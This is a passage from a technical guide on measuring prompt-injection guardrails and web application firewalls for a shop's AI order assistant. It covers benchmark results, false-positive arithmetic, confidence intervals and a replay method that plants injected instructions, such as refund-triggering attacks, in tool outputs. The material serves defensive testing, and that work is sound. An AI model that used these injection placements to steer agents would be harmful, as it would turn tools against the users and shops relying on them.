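| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

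PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai had praised for its results on BIPIA, was the best detector on that benchmark but among the worst on AgentDojo. The detection rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could be chance with only fifteen detectors. Their rankings by false-positive rate were much more similar, with a correlation of 0.67. A buyer can therefore learn something about false positives from someone else's agent benchmark, but very little about detection.

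False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Because a task usually needs several tool calls, those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, but it contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks only as short prompts. When Liu placed the InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the outputs with other attacks. The Horizon-Labs training data that Liu checked contained none of the benchmark attacks, but the developers had trained the detector on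 tool responses and documents with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent benchmarks. The explanation is plausible, but only these two detectors had enough published training data to check, and Liu searched only for exact copies.

The attacker's goal also matters. When BIPIA's attacks contained an instruction to do an unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard caught 93% of them, and no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. The shop's attack set should therefore include attempts to distort an answer or distract the assistant, as well as attempts to trigger a refund.

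The AgentDojo detection rates are less certain than they look. The totals imply that the test's 585 harmless outputs were 195 outputs repeated for each of three attack templates, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two outputs with unusually high scores. PIGuard also did poorly at its default threshold, where it flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in that test.

Liu also notes several limits. All the attacks were static, so an attacker who adapts would lower the detection rates. Both agent environments were simulations, with tidier outputs than real tools produce. Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, tested no closed commercial services and gave the judges only one prompt. The judges caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, and a different prompt might have changed those rates.

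### The replay method for the order assistant

The shop can use the same method on its isolated test copy. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. The team chooses 120 ordinary tasks and lists the correct tool calls for each. To find a late parcel, the assistant should list the customer's recent orders, open the right one and fetch its tracking record. A member of the support staff checks the lists.
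2. The team loads the invented customers and orders, sets the clock to a fixed time, and resets the data before every task. Without the reset, a task that changes an address would affect later outputs.
3. A script makes the calls with an ordinary customer's rights and saves each output as the guardrail would receive it. The team runs the script twice. Any difference between the two clean runs comes from something like a random reference number, which the team must fix before continuing.
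4. The team plants one attack, for example in the delivery note on the late order, and runs the same calls again.
5. The script compares each output with its clean version. The order record now contains the note, so the script labels it injected. The order list and tracking record haven't changed, so the team doesn't count them a second time. If nothing has changed, the attack never reached these outputs, and the team needs to find out why. If the system has cut the note short, a person decides whether enough of the attack remains.
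6. The team replaces the attack with a harmless note of similar length, such as a request that the courier ignore the broken doorbell and use the side gate, and labels the result harmless. Otherwise, a guardrail that reacts to any long note would seem to detect attacks.
7. The team sends all the outputs through the guardrail. Suppose it flags 9 of 360 clean outputs, spread over 8 tasks. The false-positive rate is 2.5%, but 8 of the 120 tasks fail, which is nearly 7%.

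This method covers only tool outputs, so chat messages and uploaded photos need their own test items. It also doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed an attack that the guardrail missed.

### Whether the detector has seen the test before

A detector has an unfair advantage if its training data contained the test items, which is called contamination. It can happen by accident. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 items of a public Polish benchmark in their own training data, so they didn't use it as a test. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) treats ProtectAI v2's perfect score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data as evidence of memorisation, but a high score alone doesn't prove memorisation.

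The largest reported drop comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, about 1,300 of them from public collections and 145 new. Many of the new ones disguised a harmful request as academic research or a company security review. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

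Some of the drops Young reports come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guardrail that blocks very little would score much better on the public part. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about 22% of the public attacks, so it was barely worse on the new ones. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's result, because by the same calculation it caught about 90% of the public attacks and only about 30% of the new ones. These estimates are rough because the paper's prompt counts don't quite add up.

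The new prompts were also harder. Young designed them to avoid openly harmful wording, while many public prompts ask for something harmful outright. Among the public prompts, difficulty seems to affect the error rate more than exposure does. The ten models together misjudged 56.9% of the jailbreaks that users had shared online in 2022 and 2023, even though developers had had years to train on them. They misjudged between 9% and 28% of the plain requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, depending on the category.

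Some of the new labels are also debatable. Young's examples of attacks include a customer asking for a late refund after a grandmother's death. The borderline cases, most of which Young counted as harmful, include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young reports agreement of 0.89 between labellers, but labellers can agree on a rule that wouldn't suit the shop.

Harder prompts in an unfamiliar style probably explain most of Qwen3Guard-8B's fall. Liu's results also suggest this, since PIGuard did no better on attacks from its training data when they appeared in a new form. Contamination may still have contributed. A researcher could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts that match the public ones in topic, wording and difficulty. If scores still fell, contamination would be the more likely cause.

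Young recommends judging guardrails by how little their scores drop on new prompts, but this measure can favour a poor guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it also blocked about a third of harmless prompts. Two models, including this one, answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% and 13.6% of responses. A test script should record these replies separately, because they are neither a block nor a pass.

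### Keeping part of the set secret

Whatever caused Qwen3Guard-8B's fall, a team needs some test items that neither the vendor nor its own developers have seen. The industry consortium MLCommons, for example, provides 12,000 practice prompts per language for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat systems, and keeps another 12,000 private for official tests.

The shop could set aside a fifth of its items, spread across channels and languages, and give them to someone outside the project. Developers would see only the scores on this secret part. If they needed to read an item to fix a fault, it would move to the open part and the holder would write a replacement. Repeatedly choosing settings by their score on the secret part would also make its scores less reliable. Górski and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where they picked their best model using the same benchmark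 they used to report its results.

Keeping items from the vendor is harder, because a hosted guardrail has to receive the text to check it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind has tried with outside partners. The model receives the test prompts inside a protected computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's internal parameters. A shop is unlikely to get such an arrangement from a guardrail vendor, but it can run an openly available guardrail on its own machines, or ask a hosted vendor to agree in writing not to keep or train on the test traffic. It should also record when it wrote each item, because an item written after the vendor last updated its model can't have been in that model's training data.

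## Measuring missed attacks and false alarms

When a team runs its attack set and its harmless set through a guardrail, it counts the attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless messages passed, and false alarms. The usual measures all come from these four counts. The table shows these measures for a guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages, first in a balanced test and then in a day of traffic at a busy site where one request in a thousand is an attack.

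| Measure | Formula | Test: 1,000 attacks, 1,000 harmless | Traffic: 100 attacks, 99,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | caught ÷ (caught + missed) | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + passed) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | caught ÷ (caught + false alarms) | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed) | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | (caught + passed) ÷ all messages | 94.5% | 99.0% |

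Precision is the share of alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, an average that is low if either one is low. The guardrail behaves identically in both columns, so its detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same. The other three measures change because they also depend on how common attacks are.

Before counting missed attacks and false alarms, the team has to decide what one item is. For indirect injections, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counts the planted instruction and the document around it as one item, because scoring the instruction alone measures something else.

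Testers also need a rule for counting failed checks. *BrowseSafe++* leaves failed and malformed responses out of its calculations, which is reasonable when comparing models' judgement. In a deployed system, though, a check that times out is a miss if the guardrail fails open and lets an attack through, and a false alarm if it fails closed and blocks a harmless message. The choice of rule can noticeably change the results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check agents' actions and counted its refusals to answer as alarms. The model's false-positive rate on one benchmark was 3.8% with the refusals and 2.8% without them.

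### When attacks are rare

In the traffic column, the guardrail catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises false alarms on 999 (1%) of the other 99,900 requests. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real. If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, it rejects 999 legitimate requests a day. If it alerts staff instead, and each alert takes three minutes to review, the reviews take about 54 hours of staff time a day.

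Accuracy hides this problem. The guardrail's accuracy in traffic is 99.0%, but a guardrail that never blocked anything would score 99.9%. F1 can favor a guardrail that blocks too much, because its formula leaves out the harmless messages that pass. When Red Hat tested two guardrails on public collections of prompts, one of them, a set of pattern rules, caught 16.5% of attacks, flagged 3.3% of harmless prompts and had an F1 of 0.28. The published figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have had an F1 above 0.7.

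A team can calculate precision for any mix of traffic:

precision = s × D ÷ (s × D + (1 − s) × F)

Here, s is the share of messages that are attacks, D is the detection rate, and F is the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, F affects precision far more than D does. In the example, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The second guardrail in Red Hat's test, a small classifier, had a precision of 97.9%. With the same error rates and one attack per thousand messages, its precision would be about 3.5%.

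An organization rarely knows what share of its messages are attacks, so it should calculate precision for several plausible shares. For the best detector in *PIDS-Bench*, precision is 89% if one in 10 messages is an attack, 43% if one in 100 is, and 7% if one in 1,000 is.

Axelsson described this effect for network intrusion detection in 2000. Yet Abbasi and colleagues found that it was still being overlooked when they audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors and calculated the results for a 2% attack rate. One detector that caught 77% of attacks raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

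Precision also depended heavily on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. The same detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with ones designed to resemble attacks. A vendor that quotes a precision figure should therefore state the share of attacks and the mix of harmless items in the test.

### How false alarms build up in an agent

A guardrail that checks every tool output has several chances to stop a harmless task. If its errors are independent and its false-positive rate per output is F, the probability that it stops a harmless task with n outputs is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. With a false-positive rate of 1% and ten outputs, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To stop only 1% of harmless ten-output tasks, the guardrail would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per output.

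Errors are rarely independent, however. Of the 307 false alarms examined in *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6% came from harmless uses of sensitive tools. A shop's guardrail with the same weakness might stop many legitimate refunds but almost no parcel searches. In Liu's replayed AgentDojo tasks, Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more harmless outputs than ProtectAI v2 but stopped about a fifth fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fell in the same tasks.

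Retries can make a false alarm much worse. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a study of models with added defences. When a harmless step was refused, the software tried again, and the same text triggered another refusal. Timeouts rose from 13% of tasks to as many as 99%.

A team should therefore count stopped tasks directly. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a harmless task as a false positive if the defence refuses unnecessarily at any point in it. The team can also measure how many harmless tasks the agent completes with and without the guardrail. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that act through a robot body, an unguarded agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. A guardrail with a false-positive rate of 26.8% reduced that to 45.2%.

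### Choosing the operating point

Many guardrails score each message and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. The number of false alarms the organisation can tolerate is a better starting point for choosing that threshold than the highest F1, which researchers often use. The threshold with the highest F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set.

Suppose the shop receives 50,000 harmless messages a day and would accept wrongly blocking 50 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The team takes 10,000 harmless messages that nobody has used for training or tuning, scores them with the guardrail, and sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores reach it. It then runs the attack set at that same threshold and measures the detection rate. If the guardrail catches too few attacks, the shop can accept more false alarms, limit what the assistant can do, or look for a better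 guardrail.

The harmless sample has to be large. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold for a false-positive rate of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, which allows only one false alarm. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 5.4%. For the shop's ten in 10,000, the range is about 0.05% to 0.18%, or 27 to 92 harmless messages blocked a day.

A threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. When Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector on a new field of work, such as banking or coding, whose tools it had never seen, its false-positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. They also ran a published monitor, AlignmentCheck, with its own decision rule and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model. It flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. The shop should therefore recheck its false-positive rate whenever it connects a new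 tool.

### Ranking well and deciding well

Papers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks messages, but a guardrail makes decisions at one threshold. If 2% of harmless messages score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.98, yet the guardrail catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

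Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found real cases close to this. They trained several detectors on about 700 prompts and tested them on collections from other sources. On a collection of 384 attacks and 384 harmless prompts, a detector that combined several methods had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A simple model based on word frequencies had a lower AUROC, 0.67, but caught 11% at the same rate. On a larger collection, with 1,993 of each, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 caught 41% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10% but only 6% at 1%.

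Harmless prompts that score higher than most attacks are a more likely cause of the gap than poor calibration, which means that scores don't match the true probability of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration largely explains the gap, but recalibration normally keeps messages in the same order, and detection at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order.

Some of the results also depend on very few harmless prompts. The test set drawn from the same sources as the training data contained only 40 of them, so a single false alarm gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%. A 1% limit therefore allows no false alarms, and the measured detection rate depends entirely on the highest-scoring harmless prompt. On that set, one detector caught 74% of attacks and another caught 55%, but a different sample of 40 harmless prompts could easily reverse the order.

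### A detector with an excellent F1

*PIDS-Bench* shows that a detector can have a high F1 on one set of prompts and still raise many false alarms on others. Its creators, Shire and Kim, tested seven detectors: three they trained themselves, two published injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on new prompts of the kind it had trained on, and it flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar topics from public collections, and 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

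Mislabelled attacks can't explain a rate that high. One of the researchers checked 200 of the difficult prompts and confirmed 197 as harmless, and a second person disagreed with only one of those 200 judgments.

Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that would meet two targets: an F1 of at least 0.95 and false alarms on at most 10% of the 872 outside prompts. They trained each of their three detectors five times and tried thresholds across the whole range. No detector met both targets at any threshold. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-alarm rate for any detector was 22.6%. In one training run of the best detector, 32.1% of the difficult prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would change very few decisions.

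This search didn't cover every threshold for the other four detectors. ProtectAI's published detector met the false-alarm target at its default setting, flagging 8.3% of the outside prompts, but its F1 was 0.90. It was at a disadvantage because it hadn't been trained on the benchmark's own data.

The 31.4% figure comes from a stress test and isn't an estimate of how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic. The researchers chose the 872 prompts by topic, and most customers of a shop never mention system prompts. If 2% of the shop's messages were like these prompts and the rest were like the easier harmless ones, the false-positive rate would be about 1.8%. For a chatbot that teaches security, where 60% of messages might be like these prompts, the rate would be about 19%. Both estimates are rough because the easier prompts were paraphrases written by a language model.

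Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on outside prompts. A shop that sends a vendor its own difficult examples could likewise see its test score improve while customers notice no difference, so it should check any fix on harmless messages from a different source.

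### How certain the numbers are

A measured rate is an estimate from a sample, so a report should include a confidence interval. Researchers calculate a 95% interval with a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For rates near 0 or 1, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which stays reliable where simpler formulas don't. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, applies it to attack success. For a measured rate p from n tests, the limits are:

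(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a guardrail catches 170 of 200 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 79% to 89%. If a guardrail flags 20 of 1,000 harmless messages, the interval for its false alarm rate is 1.3% to 3.1%. A shop that receives 50,000 harmless messages a day would then see between about 650 and 1,530 false alarms daily.

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that when a test finds no failures, two common methods give an interval from zero to zero, as if the test had proved that failures never happen. A rule of thumb called the rule of three avoids this mistake. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. A guardrail that misses none of 300 attacks could therefore still miss about 1% of such attacks. *Confidence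 intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential warning on this point in 1983.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* reports that its proposed defence flagged none of 50 harmless tasks, and concludes that the defence doesn't refuse too much. But by the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit, the defence could still flag up to 6% of such tasks. To show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

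These calculations assume independent tests, but rewordings of one attack aren't independent. Suppose the 300 attacks are ten versions each of 30 ideas. If the guardrail treats all versions of an idea alike, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%. In practice the versions differ somewhat, so the limit lies between 1% and 10%. A common remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole groups of related items, as Abbasi and colleagues did with tasks.

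*AgentGuard* (2026) used the same remedy for 300 runs of 100 tasks. With its guardrail, a coding agent completed 42% of harmless work, down from 49%, and the interval for the change ran from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3. The researchers correctly report no evidence of a systematic reduction, but the result is also compatible with a serious loss, and a buyer would need a larger test to rule that out.

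Repeated runs show whether the guardrail gives the same verdict on the same input. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 checks with each of two models, the verdicts agreed 97% of the time. Some verdicts changed even when a model was set to always choose its most likely answer. A team that uses a model as a checker should run each item several times and report how often the verdict changes. If the team runs 200 attacks five times, it should still calculate the confidence interval from 200 attacks rather than 1,000, because the repeats add no new attacks.

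### Latency and cost

A guardrail also adds delay and expense to every request, and the team can measure both in the same test. To measure delay, it should send the same messages with the guardrail on and off, using the message lengths and traffic levels it expects in production. It should report the median and the 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, because an average alone can misrepresent both typical and slow requests.

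In Red Hat's test, the pattern rules took a median of 14 milliseconds and the classifier took 45, so Red Hat describes the classifier as around three times slower. At the 95th percentile, the times were 21 and 294 milliseconds, which makes the classifier 14 times slower. Slow checks matter more in agents because one task can involve many of them. In a task with ten independent checks, there is a 40% chance that at least one takes longer than the 95th percentile.

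A guardrail that wrongly blocks safe tasks can appear to add little delay, because blocked tasks end early. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, the slowest guardrail made safe tasks take about 20 times as long, while one version of Llama Guard appeared to shorten them by 9%. That version checked the agent's plans, and Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of safe tasks at that stage, so it probably saved time by stopping work early. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing times only for tasks that the agent completes both with and without the guardrail.

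The cost per request is the number of checks multiplied by the price of each. Hosted models usually charge by the amount of text, so the team should estimate this cost using real documents and tool outputs. It should also include the cost of handling alarms, which can be much larger. If the site with 100,000 requests a day runs three checks on each request at £0.0002 per check, the checks cost £60 a day. If staff earning £20 an hour spend three minutes on each of the 1,089 alarms, reviewing them costs about £1,090. A guardrail that cost five times as much to run but raised half as many false alarms would reduce the daily total from about £1,150 to £890.

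## Testing the web application firewall

Like a guardrail, a WAF can miss attacks and block legitimate customers, and testers measure these errors with the same formulas they use for guardrails. A WAF checks whole web requests, so its test sets, unlike a guardrail's, consist of requests with addresses, headers and bodies. The harmless requests have to cover everything customers do on the site, from logging in to uploading a photo.

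### The test procedure

The tester first confirms that the WAF blocks anything by sending a well-known attack that its rules must catch, then checking for both a block page and a log entry. The result can depend on a single setting, the blocking threshold. For *WAPP* (2026), researchers at the security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt sent five standard attacks to a WAF running the Core Rule Set. All five reached the application when the threshold was 100, but the WAF stopped them all at the recommended threshold of 5.

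Next, the team replays legitimate traffic. It can record its own staff using the site as customers would, or take a sample of production traffic, replace the personal data and check that the sample contains no attacks. Invented values are a poor substitute. In the *WAPP* experiments, rules blocked none of 108 invented values, but a rule with the same confidence score blocked 28 of 43 realistic usernames, because real names contain separators that the invented values lacked.

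Replayed requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the WAF. An expired login or an unsolved captcha produces an error page, and a script that counts every error as a block will overstate the false-positive rate. The Cyshield team had to drop a feedback form from one experiment because its captcha caused a server error before the WAF classified the request.

The team then sends known web attacks, which free tools can supply. Wallarm's *Test your WAF before hackers* introduces one such tool, GoTestWAF, which sends attacks in several formats and reports which ones the WAF stopped. The team has to send the attacks where the application takes input. If the shop's chat page sends messages as JSON, a structured text format, attacks placed only in web addresses don't show whether the WAF can read a chat message.

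Results for each type of attack should be kept separate, because a single detection rate can hide differences between them. The Cyshield team tried eleven variants of its standard attacks at the recommended threshold, and the firewall blocked six (55%). It blocked all five SQL injections, but only one of the three variants of path traversal (requesting files outside the permitted folder) and none of the three variants of cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page).

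The logs show why the WAF blocked each request, and sometimes the reason is unrelated to an attack. When open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* tested Barracuda's WAF with its recommended settings, the WAF blocked nearly all traffic for having too many headers. The logs showed that it was counting about ten headers that the testers hadn't sent and that it had probably added itself. A tester who sent only attacks and didn't check the logs would have mistaken this for excellent protection. With the header limit turned off, the WAF's detection rate was 34.3%.

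Tuning should change only what is causing the fault. If a rule against SQL injection keeps blocking product reviews, the team can switch off that rule for the review field and leave it on everywhere else. Raising the threshold would also let the reviews through, but it would weaken the WAF across the whole site. The team should tune on one part of the recorded traffic and measure on the rest, since an exception written for particular requests will let those requests pass. The Cyshield team loads new rules in shadow mode, in which the WAF records what it would have blocked without blocking it.

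After tuning, the team repeats the harmless and the attack requests, because an exception can let attacks through. It should also repeat them when the vendor changes the rules, which may happen with little notice. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) lists an update on 12 October and an emergency update two days later, which added a new rule already set to block.

### The WAF Comparison Project 2026

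open-appsec is an open-source WAF that belongs to Check Point, a security company, which also sells it as CloudGuard WAF. Every year its developers compare it with competing products. In December 2025 they sent 1,040,242 legitimate requests, recorded by browsing 692 real websites, and 74,284 malicious payloads from a public collection. They ran ten products at their default settings without tuning, and tried some of them with a second profile. The table shows six of the results.

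| Product and settings | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-appsec / CloudGuard, critical profile | 99.5% | 0.56% | 99.5% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default profile | 91.0% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set | 92.3% | 18.6% | 86.8% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict profile | 97.9% | 25.4% | 86.3% |
| Cloudflare | 63.5% | 0.06% | 81.7% |
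| Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 54.4% | 71.6% |

In open-appsec's *WAF Comparison Project*, the testers' own product came first for the third year in a row. That doesn't make the figures false, and anyone can rerun the test with the published tool and data. But the testers also chose the traffic, the attacks and the measure used to rank the products. Because the payloads are public, any vendor, including Check Point, could have tuned its product against them.

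The reporting in Check Point's *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026) is also a little careless. The number of payloads is 74,284 in one place and 73,924 in another, and both versions of the report give two detection rates for Azure, one of which matches open-appsec's figure from the previous edition. These inconsistencies are too small to affect the ranking.

The default settings matter more. Azure's WAF blocked more than half of the legitimate requests. A shop using it would have to add exceptions until customers could buy things again, which might also lower its detection rate. The published figures therefore describe the products as first installed and suggest how much tuning they need, but they don't show which would be best after a month of tuning. Settings alone can change the results considerably. Of the two App Protect profiles, the strict one caught seven percentage points more attacks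 and blocked nearly nine times as many legitimate requests.

### What balanced accuracy rewards

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate D and the share of legitimate requests that pass, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate F:

balanced accuracy = (D + 1 − F) ÷ 2

ModSecurity's score is (92.3% + 81.4%) ÷ 2, or 86.8%. A WAF that blocks everything or nothing scores 50%. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test.

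Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of detection, which is a weakness because legitimate requests vastly outnumber attacks on most sites. ModSecurity scores five points more than Cloudflare even though it blocked nearly one legitimate request in five, while Cloudflare blocked about one in 1,700. With one attack per thousand requests, switching from Cloudflare to ModSecurity would block about 645 more legitimate requests for each extra attack stopped. ModSecurity still scores higher because, at that attack rate, balanced accuracy counts one missed attack as equal to 999 blocked legitimate requests.

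A shop might not accept that trade-off, because most attacks wouldn't expose its customer database even if the firewall let them through. Many are automated scans for flaws that the shop doesn't have. A customer also sends many requests on the way to the checkout, and a single block may end the sale.

The configurations rank differently if the shop first sets a limit on false positives. Only Cloudflare's configuration in the December 2025 test would meet the 0.1% limit that the shop set for its guardrail. Both of the testers' own configurations would fail. The shop would then have to decide whether Cloudflare's 63.5% detection rate is enough, or whether it could tune another product to meet the limit and still catch more attacks.

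### When a product recognises the test

Imperva, another WAF vendor, had the lowest detection rate in the previous edition, 11.97%, with almost no false positives. But SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Imperva CyberRisk Report* (2024) gave it a security score of 98.78%. open-appsec reports that it could not update Imperva's result in December 2025 because Imperva's service stopped inspecting requests soon after the test began. The service instead redirected all requests, malicious and legitimate, to a nonexistent web address containing "checkpoint". open-appsec concluded that someone had configured the service by hand to target its test tool.

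A redirect that names a competitor is hard to explain as an automatic defence, but the only published evidence comes from that competitor. Imperva does not appear to have replied publicly. Check Point's version of the report leaves out Imperva's score and the accusation.

If a WAF recognises a testing tool and blocks everything the tool sends, a test that contains only attacks will show a 100% detection rate. Sending legitimate requests from the same tool exposes the problem, because the false-positive rate is also 100%. The problem would be harder to notice if the WAF only applied stricter rules to the tool. Both error rates might then look plausible, but neither would measure how the WAF treats customers or real attackers.

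A WAF can also recognise a test for innocent reasons. Many WAFs block well-known scanning tools by name, as they should, but such a block doesn't show whether the WAF would have recognised the attack itself. The tester should check the logs to see whether the attack or the sender triggered the rule. It also helps to send a sample of both sets from an ordinary browser on another network and compare the results. The shop needs its supplier's permission to test, but it can agree on a period of several weeks without saying which tool it will use or when.

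### What changes when the application contains a model

A chat box accepts much longer and more varied text than most web forms. Customers paste in error messages, order confirmations and bits of code, any of which may match a rule written for short fields. The team should replay long chat messages and calculate their false-positive rate separately. If chat messages make up 2% of the shop's requests and the WAF blocks a fifth of those messages, the blocks add only 0.4 percentage points to the site-wide rate.

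A large upload can exceed the amount of a request that a WAF inspects. The WAF then either fails open, letting the uninspected part through, or fails closed, blocking the whole request even if it is legitimate, such as a customer's photo of a broken vase. Of the ten products in the open-appsec comparison, five failed open, three failed closed, and two inspected the whole request. Those two were the testers' own product and Google's, and Google's blocked 57% of all legitimate requests in the main test.

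Inspecting more of each request raises the risk of false alarms, because longer text gives every rule more chances to misfire. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) describes how the company raised its inspection limit to catch attacks on a critical flaw in React, software for building web pages. It soon reversed the change for customers on paid plans because, as Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) explains, existing rules began to raise far more false alarms. The team should therefore test with uploads of realistic size and check the logs to see whether the WAF inspected them in full. The application can also refuse very large requests wherever no customer needs to send them.

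Streamed replies are harder to score. Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy* describes a gateway that holds back each batch of a reply, five pieces by default, until a checking service approves it. If a later batch fails the check, the gateway ends the reply early, but it has already sent the customer's browser a success code. A test script that reads only this code will count the block as a miss, so the script has to check how the reply ended. Tests should also cover replies that the gateway can't parse, because it passes them through unchecked.

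The model's output can do damage in a browser or a database. The reply passes through the WAF on its way to the browser, but a database query that the application builds from the model's text normally does not. In the isolated copy, the tester can replace the model with a small program that always returns the same reply, including a harmless script that displays a message. If the message appears in the browser, the site runs scripts from the model, and the application's developers need to fix that even if the real model is unlikely to write one. The tester can check queries the same way, using the database log to see what arrived.

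Vendors' performance data may not cover replies. F5, which sells WAFs and AI guardrails, added reply scanning to its guardrails in July 2026. In *July 28, 2026* (2026), F5 tells customers to test the feature before using it, because the company's performance data covers only prompts. F5 also warns that scanning in both directions adds delay and cost, since replies are often much longer than prompts.

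A limit on the number of requests counts a short question and a fifty-page document the same, though the document costs far more to process. Cloudflare estimates how many tokens each prompt contains (tokens are the word fragments by which model providers usually charge), and its customers can use that estimate in their rules. To test a rate limit, the team sends traffic just below and just above it and compares the outcome with the provider's bill. The team should also simulate many legitimate users who share one address, such as the staff of a large office. A token limit at the edge counts only what the user sends, so it won't stop an assistant from calling the model in a loop.

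### Why learned allow-rules struggle with free text

An allow-rule describes what a field normally contains and blocks everything else, so it can stop attacks that no signature matches. The system in *WAPP* learns such rules from live traffic. The Cyshield team tested the learned rules on two narrow fields, a page number and a search box for letters, digits and spaces. They sent each field the five attacks that had got past the Core Rule Set. The rules blocked all ten requests and let a normal value through in each field.

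The results were much worse for a comment field. By default, the system allows a punctuation mark only if it appears in at least 90% of legitimate values. Full stops appeared in 73% of the comments, commas in 47% and apostrophes in 27%, so the rule allowed none of them. It would block "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and exclamation mark. In one test, the rule stopped all ten attacks but also blocked 39 of 50 legitimate comments.

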